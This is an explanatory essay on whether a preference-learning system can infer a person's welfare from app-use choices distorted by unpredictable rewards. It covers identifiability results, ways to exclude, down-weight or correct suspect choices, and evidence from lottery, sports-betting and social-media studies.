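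The problem is easier when the analyst knows what the person wants. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. In the woman's case, the analyst knows neither how much she values a check nor what she expects from it.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an analyst can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by observing her in two sufficiently different environments. The proof requires her rewards to stay the same in both. If there is a schedule effect, changing the reward schedule breaks this requirement, because it also changes how strongly she is drawn to check. The experiment would then show that the schedule affects her choices, but not whether she enjoys the extra checks. An analyst can learn more from models that add assumptions about how the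 schedule works, if those assumptions are right.

### A misperception that choices cannot reveal

The results so far allow for almost any kind of irrationality, but Biechy and colleagues show that a single, simple bias is enough to defeat an observer. In their model, a user chooses among options that give rewards with unknown probabilities. On each turn, she draws one plausible value for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value, a method called Thompson sampling. She sometimes misperceives the outcome, but otherwise updates her beliefs correctly.

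Let μ (mu) be the true chance that an option gives a win. Let u be the chance that she perceives a win as a win, and v the chance that she perceives a loss as a win. (This u is a probability, not the utility in the noisy-choice rule.) The chance that a turn looks like a win to her is ν (nu):

ν = u · μ + v · (1 − μ)

Suppose one check in five turns up something good, so μ = 0.2. The woman notices every good result, so u = 1, but she also counts a quarter of the empty checks as good, so v = 0.25. Then ν = 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4.

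A second woman perceives everything correctly, and her feed is good on 40 percent of checks. The two women start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to check on the first turn. If they do, each has a 40 percent chance of seeing what looks to her like a win. Whenever they have seen the same things, they hold the same beliefs and are equally likely to check on the next turn. This holds at every step, so any sequence of actions is exactly as likely from one woman as from the other, and an observer who sees only actions can do no better than guess which of them is biased. Biechy and colleagues also trained classifiers on simulated histories of up to 800 choices, and the classifiers' accuracy stayed at 50 percent. This mainly confirms that the simulation works, since the theorem rules out any other result.

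How much this matters for welfare depends on when the misperception happens. If an empty check gives the woman a small lift at the time, she has a good moment on two checks in five, and an observer who infers 0.4 is right about her experience. If an empty check feels dull but she later remembers it as worthwhile, the observer overestimates her good moments by a factor of two. The theorem covers only errors in what she perceives. If "wanting" raises her checking while she perceives every result correctly, an observer needs a different model.

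### What if the learner knows the odds?

The observer in the theorem doesn't know μ, but a casino knows exactly how often its machines pay. If a machine pays on 20 percent of plays and a customer behaves as though it pays on 40 percent, the casino has evidence that the customer's choices are distorted. Biechy and colleagues found that a simulated observer who saw both payouts and actions gradually learned which users were biased. So the theorem is a bigger obstacle for an outside researcher than for the company that runs the schedule.

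Knowing μ isn't enough to fully determine the bias, because ν = 0.4 could also come from u = 0.6 and v = 0.35. In this model, a second option with a different payout rate would show which values are right, because ν is linear in μ and two points determine a line.

A harder problem is that the model assigns a win the same value for every user. Someone who gets twice as much out of a win as most people do might, if she judges options by their average value, treat a 20 percent chance of winning as they treat a 40 percent chance. A casino that sees her playing more than the odds warrant can't tell whether she misjudges the odds or loves winning. A social platform has even less to go on, because it knows which posts it showed her but not which ones she was glad to see. If it infers that from her engagement, it assumes that engagement reflects what she values, which is what it is trying to find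 out.

### Forcing a run of failures

Biechy and colleagues propose that the observer intervene by picking an option the user already believes in and making it fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will lower her opinion of the option and switch to something else. A user with confirmation bias, who mistakes failures for successes when she is already confident, will become more confident and stay. The observer only needs to see what the user chooses after the failures.

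In the main simulation, users began by expecting the option to pay about 83 percent of the time. Sixteen failures lowered an unbiased user's estimate to 23 percent, while a user who perceived all sixteen as wins raised hers to 95 percent. That was enough to separate the two groups with a score of at least 0.9, where 1 is perfect separation. A version in which the observer caused a failure only when the user chose the option voluntarily took 27 rounds but imposed about 40 percent fewer failures on unbiased users.

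These numbers come from a simulation of an extreme bias, in which a biased user at her starting level of confidence recognises about one failure in 3,600. The test also worked for much weaker biases than the theorem covers, but 600 rounds weren't enough for the weakest ones.

The method can fail completely when the misperception is fixed and doesn't depend on the user's confidence. If v = 0, she may overlook some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win. She then perceives a forced failure as an unbiased user would, so the observer learns nothing from the test. If v is above zero, as in the example (v = 0.25), she perceives some forced failures as wins, which an unbiased user never does, so their behaviour should eventually differ. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would reliably detect the difference.

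They don't recommend using the test on real customers, since sixteen failures in a row would drive many away, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They also warn that a user who persists may simply hold a correct belief. For variable reward, this last problem undermines the test even where it would be ethical.

### When persistence is sound inference

Someone who is used to rare rewards should expect long runs of failure. If each attempt is rewarded with probability p, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n. When half of attempts are rewarded, the chance of five misses in a row is about 3 percent. When one in ten is rewarded, the chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until 29 misses. A woman whose feed is good one time in ten could therefore sit through sixteen forced failures without seeing anything unusual, because sixteen attempts in a row would all fail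 about 19 percent of the time on an ordinary day.

Suppose that a person's attempts are rewarded at random, one time in ten on average, and that she starts with a 1 percent suspicion that the rewards have stopped. By Bayes' rule, 29 misses in a row raise that suspicion to only about 18 percent, and it passes 50 percent only after 44. If half of all attempts were rewarded on average, seven misses would be enough. An observer who compared how long people carried on under the two schedules would conclude that the rarer rewards had distorted her judgement, even though she had weighed the evidence correctly.

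If she assumes the odds never change, she should persist much longer. Suppose she has had 100 wins in 1,000 attempts. Sixteen failures lower her estimate from 10 percent to 9.8 percent, and halving it would take 1,000 failures in a row. The theorem behind the test doesn't cover her, because it requires a user who is already very sure of success. With the other settings from the main simulation unchanged, it would apply only if she initially recognised fewer than one failure in 60,000.

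Animals behave roughly as this reasoning predicts. In what psychologists call the partial reinforcement extinction effect, behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time lasts longer after the rewards stop. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* reports that pigeons given food on one trial in ten take ten times as many unrewarded trials to stop responding. The paper explains this by treating the bird as a detector of changes, which needs more trials to detect that a rare reward has stopped. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a similar explanation, in which the effect depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* adds that occasional reward makes the periods before and after rewards stop harder to tell apart.

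James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, in effect ran a forced-failure test on people. Their 122 participants played a simulated slot machine that paid on either 70 or 30 percent of plays. On each trial, a participant could gamble 3p or skip. Once a participant had won £10, the machine stopped paying for 50 trials without warning. Those used to the lower rate tended to persist longer. Some difference would be expected even if participants reasoned well, because by the 5 percent standard three misses in a row would be surprising on the 70 percent machine, but it would take nine on the 30 percent machine. On mechanical slot machines, which pay on about 9 percent of plays, it would take 32.

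Other results from the experiment are harder to explain as inference. On the 30 percent machine, players who had to wait ten seconds between plays persisted longer than those who waited three, although a miss should be equally strong evidence after either wait. More impulsive players also persisted longer, and there is no obvious reason why impulsiveness should make the same losses weaker evidence. The simulated machine was also profitable while it paid, since an average win was worth 20p. Players lose money on real slot machines on average, so a gambler who correctly infers that one is still working has no financial reason to continue.

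Near misses are another case where an observer could mistake good reasoning for bias. In an experiment by Côté and colleagues, after a machine stopped paying, people played longer if it still showed near misses. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, a review, points out that the first part of the experiment had 12 near misses and 9 wins, and that every win followed a near miss, so a near miss meant a 75 percent chance of winning on the next play. Players who continued after a near miss were following a rule that had worked earlier in the experiment.

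The partial reinforcement effect may depend on the number of rewards per minute. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments that controlled for this rate. Mice that had received food on only some trials kept responding no longer than other mice after the food stopped. Another research group reached the opposite conclusion, but its mice were responding at different levels before the food stopped, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

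The difference between attempts and time matters a great deal in the woman's case. Suppose messages from friends arrive at random, about one an hour. The chance of hearing nothing falls below 5 percent after three hours, however often she looks. She learns no more about whether her friends have stopped writing by checking 29 times in ten minutes than by checking once at the end. Sound inference can explain why she still looks for messages after a quiet hour, but not why she looks 29 times in ten minutes. It also can't explain why rats approach an uncertain lever more while the food is still coming, since they have no change to detect.

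Removing the uncertainty would be a fairer test than forced failure. The platform could show on the locked screen whether any messages were waiting, and give her time to learn that the display was always right. If she still opened the app to look for messages when the display showed none, the reason could not be a belief that one might be there. She might still like opening it for its own sake, and an analyst could learn that only by asking her.

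## What does it mean to give such choices less weight?

An analyst who suspects that unpredictable rewards are inflating the woman's use of an app can handle the log in at least three ways. The analyst can exclude the suspect choices, down-weight them so that they count for less, or correct for the reward schedule by estimating how far it pushed her and subtracting that from the inferred value. "Discounting" can refer to any of these, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

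Suppose she has two apps. App A delivers new posts at set hours, and app B delivers similar posts unpredictably. On 100 occasions when she had a free minute and both apps in front of her, she opened B 80 times and A 20 times. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, B's inferred value is ln 4, or 1.39, higher than A's. The standard error is 1/√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

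Suppose also that on 16 evenings she decided in advance which app to have during the next day's coffee break, and chose B only six times. By the same rule, B is behind by about 0.5 in these choices, with a standard error of about 0.5. To combine the two estimates, a statistician weights each by one over its squared standard error, which is 16 for the free-minute choices and 4 for the evening ones. The result is (16 × 1.39 − 4 × 0.5)/20 = 1.01, so B still looks clearly better.

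### Exclusion

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) bases welfare on what people choose, not on how they feel. It describes a choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the time of the decision, that may sway the person but should not matter to someone choosing on her behalf. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when both are available. Neither app is unambiguously better than the other, because she sometimes picked each.

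An analyst can reduce such conflicts by removing choices from the "welfare-relevant domain", the set of choices that count as evidence. But removing the 20 choices of A and the evening choices would rank B unambiguously above A, and removing every choice of B would do the reverse. The analyst therefore needs a reason for each removal that does not depend on which app it favours.

For Bernheim and Rangel, the main reason to give a choice less weight is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact, misjudged the consequences or been slow to learn from experience. They give the example of a man who chooses one option when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the choice he made after hearing everything is the better guide. The analyst can't tell from his choices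 that the room was dark, and has to find out some other way. For app B, a short quiz on how often it has anything new might provide similar evidence.

Where hard evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst provisionally treat a choice as suspect, as long as others can check whether the result changes when it is included again. Here, excluding the free-minute choices reverses the result, moving B from 1.01 ahead to 0.5 behind.

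A suspect choice may still be the right one. Eight years later, Bernheim revised the framework so that a choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options and would have chosen differently if she had understood them. For example, Norma picks a yellow box over a red one because she thinks the yellow box contains bananas. It actually contains pears, and the red one contains apples. If she likes pears more than apples, she has made the right choice for the wrong reason. Similarly, the woman may overestimate how often B has something new and still prefer B once she knows the truth.

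The evening choices are not necessarily a better guide to her welfare just because she made them calmly and in advance. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could equally argue that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Asking her which of her choices to follow doesn't settle the matter, because she would have to answer in advance too. Following the choice she makes most often doesn't settle it either. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that the conditions in which people judge best may be rare, and that there are several ways to count how often a choice occurs. The free-minute choices outnumber the evening ones largely because a day contains many free minutes and only one evening.

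By this standard, variable reward makes a choice suspect if it leads her to overestimate what B will deliver. But if the extra pull is "wanting", she may understand both apps perfectly. Bernheim and Rangel allow that impairments which stop people from doing what they intend could also matter. In a separate model of addiction, they argue that drugs disrupt the brain's ability to predict rewards from cues. But Bernheim later called the basis for that judgement narrow and specific to substance addiction, so an analyst can't simply extend it to a feed.

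Excluding suspect choices can also leave almost none from which to infer a person's welfare, as with severe dementia. In such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound. For app B, these might be users who have shown they know its odds, although they may differ from her in how much they enjoy it.

### Down-weighting

An analyst who partly trusts the free-minute choices can raise their likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices for a given value of B's advantage. It is proportional to p⁸⁰(1 − p)²⁰, where p is the probability of choosing B at that value. With w = 0.25 it becomes p²⁰(1 − p)⁵, as if she had chosen 25 times and picked B 20 times. The best estimate of B's advantage is still 1.39, but its standard error doubles to 0.5.

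Lin, Tarp and Evans (2023) use this method in medicine in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*. They give data from a randomised trial full weight and raise the likelihood of patients' ordinary health records to a power. A power of 1 gives the records full weight too, and a power of 0 excludes them.

In the app example, w = 0.25 gives the free-minute and evening choices equal weight, and the combined estimate falls from 1.01 to 0.44. It falls only because the data include the evening choices. Without them, a recommender that ranked the apps by estimated value would put B first by the same 1.39 at any w above zero.

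Down-weighting is designed for a different problem. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, review 218 methods for applying results from one group of patients to another, such as from adults to children. They explain that the power prior, the Bayesian form of down-weighting, assumes that both sets of data reflect the same underlying value. A schedule effect breaks that assumption, because the free-minute choices reflect e + s, B's advantage in experienced utility plus the schedule effect, whereas the analyst hopes that the evening choices reflect something closer to e alone. Down-weighting treats s as noise, although s pushes her towards B every time.

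More data makes this worse. Lin and colleagues note that a larger sample doesn't remove the bias in observational data. If the woman made 10,000 free-minute choices and picked B 80 percent of the time, the combined estimate at w = 0.25 would be 1.37, and the evening choices would hardly matter. If an analyst kept w fixed, the discount would lose its effect as the log grew.

The weight can instead depend on how well the two sources agree. Of the 184 Bayesian methods that Wang and colleagues found, 164 work this way and 20 use fixed weights. Lin and colleagues describe a related approach that uses the gap between the two estimates as a measure of bias, then chooses the weighted average with the smallest expected squared error. With the gap of 1.89 here, the free-minute choices would get about 6 percent of the weight, and the combined estimate would be −0.38.

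This improves on a fixed weight, but it requires enough trusted evidence to show that the sources disagree. With a quarter as many evening choices, their standard error would be about 1, and a gap of 1.89 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Lin and colleagues warn about this problem in methods that pool two sources unless a test detects a conflict. When the trusted sample is small, the test rarely detects one, so the biased data get full weight.

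Lowering β increases B's estimated lead, even though it may look like another way to trust her choices less. At β = 0.25, the same 80 choices imply that B is ahead by (ln 4)/0.25, or about 5.55. If she chooses that erratically and still picks B four times out of five, the rule implies that B must be far better.

### Correction

Correction changes the estimate itself. If the analyst has good reason to think that s = 1.1, subtracting it from 1.39 leaves B ahead by 0.29 on the free-minute choices, and by 0.13 after adding the evening ones. If s were more than 1.39, the free-minute choices alone would favour A after correction, a result that no value of w could produce.

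But the analyst won't know s exactly. If its standard error is 0.5, the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56, not the 0.25 it would be if s were known exactly. The free-minute choices should then get less weight than the evening ones, and the combined estimate falls to −0.15. This puts A slightly ahead, even though the best guess at s is still 1.1.

| Treatment of the 100 free-minute choices | B's advantage from these choices (standard error) | After adding the evening choices (standard error) |
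|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1.39 (0.25) | 1.01 (0.22) |
| Down-weighting, w = 0.25 | 1.39 (0.50) | 0.44 (0.35) |
| Exclusion | none | −0.50 (0.50) |
| Correction, s = 1.1 exactly | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.13 (0.22) |
| Correction, s = 1.1 with error 0.5 | 0.29 (0.56) | −0.15 (0.37) |

Collecting more choices won't make s less uncertain. With 10,000 choices, the error of the corrected estimate would still be slightly above 0.5, because nearly all of it comes from the uncertainty in s.

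The analyst also can't estimate s from the gap between the two kinds of choice and treat it as new information. The gap is 1.89, and subtracting it from 1.39 gives −0.5, which is just the evening result. Adding the evening choices again would count them twice. An experiment that switched B to a regular schedule would provide separate evidence, but she may enjoy the suspense, so the analyst would still have to decide how much of the change in her choices to subtract.

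Bernheim acknowledges that an analyst who understood someone's thinking well enough could reinterpret a mistaken choice instead of discarding it, but suspects that this is usually beyond current science. Excluding choices is easier, because the analyst needs a good reason to doubt them but doesn't have to measure the distortion. However, this also discards whatever the 100 choices could have revealed about her tastes.

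### Can choices reveal mistakes?

Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about correction. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they argue that choices can sometimes reveal both a person's mistakes and her preferences. The analyst starts with choices where it is obvious what the person wants, uses them to infer her beliefs, and then uses those beliefs to interpret choices where her wants are less clear.

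In their example, a person bets on a fair coin. After seeing three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. The bet she takes is worse unless she expects tails. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and when she hasn't seen any flips she takes the better bet. If money is worth the same to her however the coin lands, these choices show that she believes the gambler's fallacy, which is that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

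Next she chooses between two bets that pay in fruit, after the coin has landed heads three times. The first pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. The second pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She picks the first. Since she expects tails, she is giving up five apples for four oranges, so she must like oranges more. An analyst who assumed that she knew the true odds would struggle to make sense of this choice.

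An analyst could try something similar with app B by offering the woman small cash bets on whether the next refresh will bring a message from a friend. Suppose she bets as though the chance is 40 percent when it is 20 percent, and her choices when she knows a message is waiting show that seeing one is worth 5.5 on the utility scale. Her mistaken belief then adds (0.4 − 0.2) × 5.5 = 1.1 to the apparent value of opening B, which would justify the s used above.

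This argument assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not a message arrives, that the belief behind her bets also guides what she opens, and that she has no other reason to choose B. If she bets accurately and still opens B 80 times out of 100, the method finds no mistake, and the analyst can't tell whether she opens B from taste or from "wanting".

Kőszegi and Rabin concede that the bets in their coin example could be explained without assuming a mistake, if the person enjoys betting on heads after three tails. They reject this explanation because it requires a new taste for each pattern of bets, while the gambler's fallacy predicts the patterns in advance. Their argument is convincing for coins, but enjoying suspense isn't an odd taste invented to explain the data.

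Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that even a perfect model of her behaviour wouldn't show whether B's unpredictability biases her choices or is part of what she enjoys. Two analysts could agree that it adds 1.1 to B's pull and still disagree about which it is.

Addiction is a harder case for Kőszegi and Rabin than coin flips. They cite an experiment in which people addicted to heroin put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were craving at the time offered more than those who weren't, although the future situation was the same. Kőszegi and Rabin infer that people who aren't craving underestimate how strong the craving will be. But someone who thinks craving inflates "wanting" could equally say the higher offers were too high. The experiment shows that people's current state affects their choices, but an analyst needs a further assumption to decide which choices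 to correct.

Knowing which app she prefers also doesn't tell us whether she is better off having both on her phone. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that even a fully rational person's choices can't reveal which set of options is best for her, because having an option can affect her whether or not she takes it. She might be happiest with only A on her phone, less happy opening B when she has both, and least happy resisting B. She would then be right to open B whenever it was there, but still better off without it. She might never delete it, because deleting it would feel like admitting weakness. For cases where choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, combine choices with reports of well-being.

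### When the chooser was right

If the woman enjoys B more, every form of discounting loses information. Suppose s = 0 and B is better by 1.39. Correcting by 1.1 makes the apps look almost equal. Excluding the free-minute choices makes A look better, and a system that acted on this would leave her 1.39 worse off each time it gave her A.

Bernheim offers some protection against this error. A choice isn't suspect just because the analyst finds it strange or would choose differently, and an analyst shouldn't claim a distortion that nothing could remove. If an economist says that Norman prefers salad and only habit stops him from ordering it, but Norman wouldn't order it in any setting, the economist has probably invented the preference. By this standard, anyone who says that the schedule hides a preference for A should be able to describe a setting in which she would choose A. The evening choices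 are one such setting, but they are weak evidence, since choosing by a fair coin would give A at least ten times out of 16 about 23 percent of the time.

Even a probable distortion may not reverse the ranking. If we leave the evening choices aside and assume that s is either 0 or 2, B is either better by 1.39 or worse by 0.61. She would lose more by missing out on B if she truly enjoys it than by using it if she doesn't, so B is the better bet unless the probability of distortion is above about 69 percent.

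People also differ in how much their choices are distorted. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, study shoppers who react too little to sales taxes that are hard to notice. They show that a tax has a higher economic cost when the size of this mistake varies more between shoppers, so the average mistake isn't enough to work out that cost.

The same problem arises if a platform uses one value of s for everyone. Suppose two women each open B 80 times out of 100, but s is 0 for the first and 2.2 for the second. B is then better than A by 1.39 for the first woman and worse by 0.81 for the second. Subtracting the average s of 1.1 gives 0.29 for both, which is the correct average but wrong for each woman. Giving both women B would gain them an average of 0.29 compared with A, and giving each the app that suits her would gain them an average of 0.69. The platform can't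 tell from these logs which app suits which woman, because their records are identical.

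## How large should the discount be?

A platform needs evidence from outside the log to tell apart two women with identical logs. Economists who study gambling and phone use have collected such evidence by testing whether people understand what they are buying and finding out what they would pay to change their own future behaviour. They then estimate how much less people would buy, bet or scroll without mistaken beliefs or self-control problems. These estimates are the best guide so far to the size of a discount, although none comes from an experiment that changed a reward schedule.

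### Lottery players who understand the odds

Americans spent $87 billion on lottery tickets in 2019. Supporters think people are paying for the pleasure of imagining a win, while critics think lotteries take money from people who are bad at maths. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the spending comes from mistakes in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, and predicted that Americans would spend 43 percent less if they were unbiased.

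The prediction is based on a survey of 2,879 people from randomly selected American households. They reported their monthly lottery spending and answered questions about six possible biases. Some questions tested their financial knowledge and statistical reasoning, including whether they believed the gambler's fallacy. Respondents also reported whether they played too much, what share of ticket sales they thought went back to players, whether they expected to win more than the average player, and how much they thought an extra $100,000 would raise a winner's satisfaction with life. Finally, they answered questions about their tastes, including whether playing seemed fun and whether they enjoyed imagining a win.

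Lockwood and colleagues then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(spending + 1) = τ · b + c · x + error

Here b is a person's set of bias scores, measured relative to an unbiased benchmark, and x contains the answers about tastes, as well as income, education, age and other characteristics. The coefficients τ (tau) show how spending rises with each bias among people who are alike in x. The researchers predict someone's unbiased spending by setting b to zero. Suppose a man spends $20 a month and his biases add 0.69 to the left-hand side. Because exp(0.69) is about 2, his predicted spending without them is 21/2 − 1, or $9.50. Repeating this for every player gives the 43 percent. The figure rose to 47 percent when the researchers used a second survey, a year later, to correct for noise in people's answers.

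The method assumes that people who do well on the tests show what everyone else would want if they understood lotteries equally well. It resembles Bernheim and Rangel's suggestion of borrowing the choices of similar people whose decisions are sound, and has the same weakness. People who are good with numbers may also have hobbies they like more than lotteries, or friends who look down on playing. The questions about taste account for some of these differences. Adding them raised the share of variation in spending that the equation explained from 16 to 36 percent and considerably weakened the link between bias and spending. Better questions might weaken it further, in which case 43 percent is too high.

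But controlling for taste can also hide bias. A man who overestimates the chance of a jackpot may enjoy imagining it more as a result, and the equation then counts part of his mistake as taste. Lockwood and colleagues warn that their prediction is not an estimate of what would happen if someone actually removed the biases.

Some mistakes also reduce spending. The average person in the survey believed that 29 percent of ticket money goes back to players as prizes, but the true share is 60 percent. The researchers estimate that this error alone lowers spending by about 10 percent. An analyst who assumed that gamblers always overrate their prospects would correct for this error in the wrong direction.

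Lockwood and colleagues attribute the remaining 57 percent to other factors, such as entertainment and the pleasure of anticipation. But they calculate this share by subtraction, so it also includes any influence that their six measures missed. Scratch cards and other instant games, which made up 65 percent of lottery sales in 2019, show the result immediately, much as slot machines do. If occasional wins make people buy more cards without enjoying them more, and this happens equally to people who are good and bad at maths, the 57 percent includes the whole effect. The survey question about playing too much might detect some of it, but only in people who regret the extra purchases. 71 percent of respondents said they played the right amount, and more answered "too little" than "too much".

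The size of the discount also depends on what the analyst discounts. Lockwood and colleagues estimate that people act as if the jackpot deserved 230 times the weight its probability justifies, and they attribute about 30 percent of the excess to bias. Their research therefore supports both a 43 percent cut in spending and a 30 percent cut in the extra weight people give to winning.

### Bettors who expect to break even

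Sports betting allows a more direct test of beliefs, because an analyst can compare the results a person expects with the results that person gets. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, recruited 444 frequent bettors, who bet a median of $153 a week. Participants gave the researchers access to their betting records and predicted how much they would win or lose per $100 bet over the next 30 days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost 7.5 cents for every dollar they bet.

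Paying some participants for accurate predictions made no difference to their overestimates, so people don't seem to have been boasting. The error was much larger among people who put a high share of their money on parlays, which are bets that pay only if several things all happen. They overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than people with a low share did.

The 7.5 cents is a mistake about the price of betting, and correcting it would not stop everyone from betting. Someone who gets 10 cents' worth of fun from each dollar bet would keep betting after learning the true price. Brown and colleagues asked participants what they would need in return for giving up betting for a month. The answers implied that, on average, betting was worth more to them than their overoptimism cost them. So even if a large discount applies to how much people bet, they can still be better off than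 if they didn't bet at all.

Some betting companies show bettors their past results. The researchers tried this as a remedy for overoptimism on a random half of the participants, but it didn't lower their predictions on average, and it worked no better on the most overoptimistic. It failed because people already knew how they had done. If anything, they remembered their results as slightly worse than they were, but they expected future results to be different. Brown and colleagues suggest that bettors may attribute their losses to bad luck and their wins to skill.

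This weakens Pareto's argument that repetition corrects mistakes. These bettors had plenty of experience and kept a fairly accurate tally, but still expected too much from the next bet. The woman with the phone might likewise remember that most of yesterday's checks turned up nothing, and still think that today's will be better.

### A bonus for betting less

If someone bets more in the moment than she would have chosen in advance, she has what economists call a self-control problem, and accurate beliefs would not help her. To measure this problem, Brown and colleagues offered a "Bet Less Bonus", which paid participants about 2 cents for each dollar by which they reduced their betting over 30 days. The measure is based on how much cash people would turn down to get the bonus. The researchers compare the bonus to a swear jar in Stanford IFDM's policy brief on the experiment, *Sports Betting's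 Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* (2026).

Suppose a bettor would wager $1,000 next month without the bonus and $800 with it, and the bonus pays 2 cents for every dollar her betting falls below $1,200. She would collect $8. If she has no self-control problem, the bonus is worth less than $8 to her, because she gives up $200 of betting she would have enjoyed. She drops only bets worth less than 2 cents per dollar to her, so they are worth perhaps 1 cent per dollar on average, or $2 altogether. She should therefore value the bonus at $6. If she turns down $7.40 in cash to have it, she would pay the extra $1.40 to make her future self bet $200 less, which is 0.7 cents per dollar.

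The real participants valued the bonus at $17.58 on average. Brown and colleagues calculated that people without self-control problems would have valued it at $15.72, so the participants were willing to pay 12 percent more. Dividing the $1.86 difference by the $274 reduction they expected also gives 0.7 cents per dollar, less than a tenth of what they lost through overoptimism.

This comes closer than the lottery survey to measuring "wanting". Someone who feels the pull to bet when the app is open, but not when she is planning the month, should pay for help resisting it if she knows this about herself. Someone who doesn't foresee the pull wouldn't pay, so the researchers also compared how much people expected to bet with how much they did. Participants didn't underestimate their betting, which suggests that few were surprised by how much they bet. But they may be an unusually self-controlled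 group. Only 2 percent said they bet because they couldn't stop, and participants scored lower on a test for problem gambling than weekly bettors in a broader survey.

A simpler way to reveal a self-control problem is to offer people a limit and see whether they accept it. The researchers required a random half of the participants to set a weekly limit for each account, but let them set it too high to matter. The chosen limits would have reduced betting by only 3 percent, while removing self-control problems would have reduced it by nearly 8 percent, judging from the bonus. According to Stanford IFDM, people avoided limits mainly because they didn't know how much they would want to bet. For example, a fan can't tell in April whether her team will be in a final in June. The bonus lets her bet on the final at a small cost, but a strict limit might stop her.

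Bettors without signs of a self-control problem almost never set a limit low enough to restrict their betting. Setting such a limit is therefore good evidence that a person wants to prevent some of her own future betting, but a learner shouldn't conclude that everyone who sets no limit is content with their betting.

### Time limits and payments for using apps less

Limits were far more popular in an experiment on phones. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78 percent set limits that restricted them and were still using them in the final weeks. The group offered limits spent 22 minutes a day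 (16 percent) less on the apps than the control group, and participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

The researchers helped participants set limits that matched their ideal use, which probably made the limits more popular. But the sports bettors got similar help, including a reminder of their ideal, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may find it easier to predict how much time they will want to spend on Instagram than how much they will want to bet. People are also less happy with their social media use. Brown and colleagues note that more than half of the people in an earlier survey said they used social media too much, whereas only 20 percent of the bettors said they bet too much.

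People might also accept a limit to please the experimenters, or without thinking it through. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that their participants kept the limits for weeks. The researchers also offered a bonus of $2.50 for each hour people cut from their use over three weeks, and the value people placed on this bonus implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did.

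The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. People who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using an app today therefore seems to increase the desire to use it later. When Allcott and colleagues included this habit in a model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. This is more than twice the reduction from limits, because in the model excess use on one day also adds to excess use on the next.

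*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a follow-up with almost the same title, describes how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants, and for more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The paper also notes that the experiment took place in 2020, before short videos spread across most platforms, so the average may have changed since. The bonus slightly improved an overall measure of well-being, mostly because people found it easier to concentrate. It had no significant effect on happiness, even though people spent almost an hour less a day on these apps.

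Allcott and colleagues are now studying how strict a limit needs to be. In the original experiment, some participants could override a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all. If temptation passes quickly, a person who has to wait five minutes for more time is choosing for a moment when she will be less tempted. This could give a preference learner an easy way to collect advance choices. A feed could occasionally offer the woman another ten minutes, starting five minutes from now, and compare her answers with what she does when the next post is already on the screen.

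Purchases can reveal intentions too. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied viewers of a drama with 80 one-minute episodes, who paid with tokens sold in packages. The larger packages were better value, so anyone planning to watch a lot should have bought one, but many people bought small packages repeatedly. Bao infers that viewers who bought at least one package intended to watch for 28 minutes on average. They actually watched for 51, so by this measure 45 percent of their viewing was unplanned.

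A cautious viewer might also start with a small package to find out whether the drama is any good. This can explain the first purchase better than the fourth, and Bao found that the number of episodes people had seen made no difference to how likely they were to break their apparent plan to stop. Still, someone who keeps buying may have learned that the story is better than she expected, in which case her later purchases are a better guide to what she values than her original plan.

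### What the estimates leave out

The 31 percent for social media may not apply to the woman's log. The researchers measured minutes, not checks, and someone who checks forty times for a few seconds each may have little in common with someone who watches videos for an hour. The inferred value is also very sensitive to the discount. Applying 31 percent would leave 28 of her forty checks, a cut of less than a third. Under the noisy-choice rule, with fifty opportunities a day and β = 1, the inferred value of a check would fall by more than four-fifths, from 1.39 to 0.24.

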